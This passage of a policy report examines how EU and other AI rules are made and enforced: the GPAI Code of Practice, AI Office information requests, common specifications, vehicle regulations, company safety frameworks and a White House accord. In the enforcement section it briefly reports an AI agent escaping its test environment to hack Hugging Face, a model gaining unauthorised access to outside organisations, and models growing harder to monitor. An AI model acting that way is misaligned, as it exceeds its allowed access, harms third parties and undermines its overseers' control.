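The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the work. It appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to run four working groups and write the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary meeting, with almost 1,000 participants |
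| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Date by which the Act wanted the Code ready |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and member states judge the Code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The developers' duties start to apply |

The Code came out ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties began. Even so, it was finished in just over nine months, a quarter of the time between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the publication of EN 18286.

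The Code was quick to write mainly because nobody voted on it. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. A company or campaign group that objected could only try to persuade the chairs, whereas a national standards body can vote against a draft European standard. The chairs could also build on safety frameworks that several AI companies had already published.

The final text has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which applies only to models with systemic risk, commits a developer to writing a safety framework, evaluating each model and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days.

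The most important dispute was over which risks every developer must assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final Code requires every developer of such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants did not. The workshops gave developers a better chance to argue for what they wanted, but this doesn't prove that they brought about the change on discrimination.

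By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Article 53 of the Act lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code therefore still bears the burden of proof.

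In practice the difference may be small, since the Commission has judged the Code adequate and would find it awkward to fine a company for following it. Following the Code protects a company less in court, where a judge doesn't have to accept the Commission's opinion of it.

No standards for general-purpose models are in development. The European Parliament noted that the Commission had still not requested any by October 2026 and was directing companies to the Code instead.

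The EU has also given up one way of strengthening the Code. Article 56 originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, which might have extended it to companies like Meta that had not signed. The European Parliament and Council replaced that provision in the 2026 amendment, so the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

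The AI Office can start a revision of the Code whenever the technology requires one, with no enquiry or national vote. However, the first version was produced so quickly that parts of it are hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines a single commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code divides this into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study interprets them using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, and adds a checklist. Developers evidently still needed help assigning these responsibilities to their staff fifteen months after the Code was published.

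### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler is a lawyer whose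 firm represents such developers, so he saw the requests from their side. If he is right, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it.

The Office had more to ask about after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

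In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

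It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes from testing, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that this exemption covers an escaped test model. The Commission could answer that a developer with models already on sale in the EU has to manage their risks throughout, including while testing new versions. A standard would not settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what the law covers.

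After four months, the only enforcement steps on the public record are questions. Three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the Commission in an open letter to EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. A standard that replaced the Code would have the same weakness unless it included tests that outsiders could repeat.

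The EU has begun enforcing the AI Act's rules for large models without any harmonised standard, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems largely because standards were missing. It could enforce the rules for large models because they have few developers, most of them rich, and a single office supervises them. High-risk systems come from thousands of companies, many of them small, and are supervised by national authorities that might each interpret a vague code differently.

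### Common specifications

Article 41 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a stronger tool for high-risk systems. It can write "common specifications", which are technical rules that give a presumption of conformity. The Commission's FAQ wrongly calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards".

The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

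- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- they do not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights
- they do not comply with the request

In addition, no standard covering the requirements may have been cited, and the Commission must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

The second item on the list has applied to the AI Act standards since they missed the August 2025 deadline. The citation of EN 18286 doesn't prevent the Commission from adopting common specifications for high-risk systems, because those can cover only the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 supports Article 17. The remaining question is whether a standard can be expected within a "reasonable period", which the Act doesn't define. The Commission could hardly claim that it expected no standard on logging, because that draft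 is already open to comment. It would have a better case on general accuracy and robustness, which are missing from the July 2026 list of JTC 21's main projects. But those subjects also have no accepted tests, so Commission officials would face the same problem as the committee.

The Commission can't use this power for general-purpose models yet. It has never requested a standard for them, so the first condition is not met. Until it requests one, developers of these models have no route to a presumption of conformity.

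To adopt a common specification, the Commission must inform the committee of national officials that oversees standardisation, consult the AI Act's advisory forum, and put the text to a vote of member states. The standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of the forum, so they can comment on the rules meant to replace their own. According to Uuk, the forum did not elect its chairs or adopt its rules of procedure until its second meeting, on 16 November 2026.

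A company that doesn't follow a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, which it doesn't have to do for a harmonised standard. This makes common specifications closer to ordinary law. They are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal each part once it cites a standard on the same requirement.

The 2026 amendment left Article 41 unchanged but made common specifications slightly more useful. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), following a common specification also creates a presumption of conformity with the safety requirements for high-risk AI in EU machinery law. Common specifications would have been more important under the Commission's original plan for the postponement, because the Commission could have ended the wait for standards by writing the rules itself.

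The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for AI, but since 2022 it has set them for certain high-risk medical tests. A test for screening blood donors for HIV, for example, must give a negative result for at least 99.5% of a sample of at least 5,000 uninfected donors. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves limits of this kind to each company. Regulators could set one for HIV tests because laboratories can establish whether a donor has HIV, and because every test of this type does the same job. A limit for "high-risk AI" would have to suit products as different as hiring software and medical scanners.

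Industry accepts common specifications only as a fallback. A joint statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, asks for strict conditions to prevent the Commission from building a parallel system. It proposes the wording in the EU's machinery law as a model for other laws. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) also wants common specifications kept for exceptional cases. Its policy brief, *Common Specifications*, warns that the copyright in them is unsettled. This matters if the Commission wants to reuse text from an ISO standard, because ISO sells its standards and a common specification is a public law. The Board also expected confusion if the EU extended common specifications to more laws shortly before reforming standardisation as a whole.

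The European Parliament took a similar position on other product laws, describing common specifications as a last resort for urgent concerns. The Commission could adopt them only until the new standardisation law takes effect.

### The proposal to replace the standardisation regulation

The European Commission proposed a new law on standards on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The law would replace Regulation 1025/2012, the legal basis for harmonised standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), from OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, lists the reasons for the change, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, difficulty adapting to fast-moving technology such as software, and limited access to the texts.

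EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the main changes. The table compares each one with what happened with the AI standards.

| Proposed change | Likely effect on a case like the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines for requested standards | Small, since JTC 21 had deadlines and missed both |
| Common specifications as a "targeted fallback" | Depends on how soon the Commission may use them |
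| Wider use of technical specifications from outside the European bodies | Could help where a suitable text exists, as on security |
| Interim documents that support conformity | Could help companies while a full standard is in progress |
| Help from other standards organisations on urgent or specialised work | Could ease the shortage of experts |
| Stronger duties to include small companies, civil society and academics | Broader input, but probably no faster |
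| Free access to standards developed under EU law | No effect on speed; would help small companies |

The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average development time from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which is already shorter than the new average. The interim documents look like the most useful idea for machine learning. They could work like an ISO PAS, but with some legal value, and a committee could publish the parts it had agreed on, such as logging, while it argued about robustness.

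The main risk is that companies may start relying on text that has had less scrutiny. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants standards on time but insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also wants a permanent team in the Commission, rather than outside consultants, to check standards. Commission staff already check the AI standards.

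SMEunited, which represents small companies, has a different concern. It argues in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing the role of standards to supporting EU legislation, when they also matter for competitiveness. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other groups welcome the proposal's objectives but call for stronger representation of small companies.

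The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. The German occupational safety body KAN explained in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission planned the proposal as part of a package with two other revisions of product law. A package of that size will probably not help with the standards that companies need by December 2027.

### Vehicle rules from governments

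Governments already write technical rules for cars, which need approval before sale in most large markets. Many countries base theirs on UN regulations, which governments negotiate in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. GRVA, the working party that ISO briefed on ISO/PAS 8800 in 2021, prepares the regulations on automated driving.

The Forum adopted its first regulation on a self-driving feature, UN Regulation 157, in June 2020. It originally covered motorway systems that drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour, like BMW's traffic jam system. At any speed the system is allowed to drive, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into its path at up to 5 kilometres an hour, provided nothing blocks the view. This requirement sets no miss rate for the detector. Inspectors test what the car does, so the rule applies equally to systems built from separate modules and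 to end-to-end networks. But a car that passes on a test track can still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk.

A broader draft regulation for automated driving systems is meant to cover such cases. The World Forum merged two expert groups in 2024 and gave them until June 2026 to finish, though their preparatory work began around 2019. GRVA approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the Forum for a vote in June. If adopted then, it could take effect from early 2027. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring after sale. It resembles UL 4600 in requiring a safety case, but a public authority decides whether to accept the argument.

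A UN regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the governments voting, more than the two-thirds of participating members that an ISO standard needs. Governments can still adopt one quickly if the main car-producing countries want it. It also has more force than a standard, since a manufacturer must meet it to get approval in the countries that apply it.

The EU went further in 2022, when the Commission adopted type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles with an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. To confirm that target with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 vehicles driving day and night almost three and a half years. The target applies to the whole vehicle, so engineers still have to work out what it means for a pedestrian detector, the step that Werling and colleagues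 found missing from ISO/PAS 8800.

China moved faster on driver assistance, where a human has to supervise. In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using its assistance system shortly before the crash. Less than six months later, on 17 September, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for such systems, and it took comments for about two months. The draft requires checks that drivers are paying attention, as well as tests on tracks and public roads. The standard was due to apply from 2027. Carmakers help write Chinese vehicle standards, but the government decides when a text is finished, and manufacturers can't sell new models that don't comply. The ministry could also draw on existing voluntary standards, so some of the work was done before those six months.

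### Company frameworks and the White House accord

The developers of the most advanced AI models have written rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model has those abilities. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

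A company can revise its framework as soon as it learns something new, and its staff know the models better than any committee does. But it can also relax the framework just as easily. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause includes conditions, such as announcing the change publicly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

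Laws have begun to give these frameworks some legal force. Signatories of the EU Code must write one and share it with the AI Office. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In both cases, the company still chooses most of the framework's content.

The White House has asked for common minimum rules. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027,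 four months after the signing.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can only check a company against the company's own rules or the auditor's judgement. Four months is also very little time to write new requirements, so the first version will probably draw heavily on what the six companies already do.

### Speed, legitimacy and expertise

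| Route | Time taken | Who has the final say | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 9 months | Independent chairs on the text; Commission and member states on its adequacy | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Common specifications | None adopted for AI | Commission, after a vote of member states | Presumption of conformity |
| UN regulation on automated driving | About 2 years, after 5 years of preparation | Governments | Condition of approval where a country applies it |
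| Chinese driver-assistance standard | Under 6 months from crash to public draft | Chinese government | Condition of sale |
| Company frameworks | Up to the company | The company | Little, except where a law requires them |
| White House internal-control standards | 4 months planned | White House and the companies | Voluntary |

Governments and companies set requirements faster than the standards committees did, but they avoided the same difficult decisions. The EU Code tells each developer to define its own levels of systemic risk and decide which are acceptable, much as ISO/PAS 8800 leaves error limits to the carmaker. The AI texts that come closest to setting limits are the ones governments wrote for cars. Governments can do this because people broadly agree on what a safe car should avoid.

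Governments have the better claim to decide questions of value, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable in hiring software. Member states vote on a common specification, the courts can review it, and anyone can read it for free. JTC 21 leaves such questions to committee members whose employers are secret, and the Ombudsman could not change that. The chairs of the Code were at least publicly named, though nobody elected them or could vote down their text.

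Expertise is a weaker argument for committees than it first appears, because governments and JTC 21 both lack specialists and would have to recruit from the same small group. The Commission could pay its experts, which would help people who can't afford to volunteer. But it would lose the test that a draft gets when dozens of national experts from different industries try to apply it to their own products.

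The regulated companies take part in all of these routes. They sit on JTC 21, had their own workshops on the Code, and write their frameworks alone. But a committee gives their opponents a formal right to object and gives national bodies a vote. In a faster process, protection against capture by the companies depends on how independent the chairs or officials are, so it matters more who appoints them and whether the comments they receive are public.

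Common specifications could also speed up the committees without replacing them. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, rivals hold out for less time if a neutral party will settle the matter on a known date. The Commission could do this by announcing that it will write the rules on accuracy itself if no draft has reached enquiry by a set day. The threat is weak at present because Article 41 does not define its "reasonable period", and because the committee knows that the Commission has no accepted robustness test either. A fixed date would be much more convincing for logging and human oversight, where the Commission could plausibly write adequate rules.
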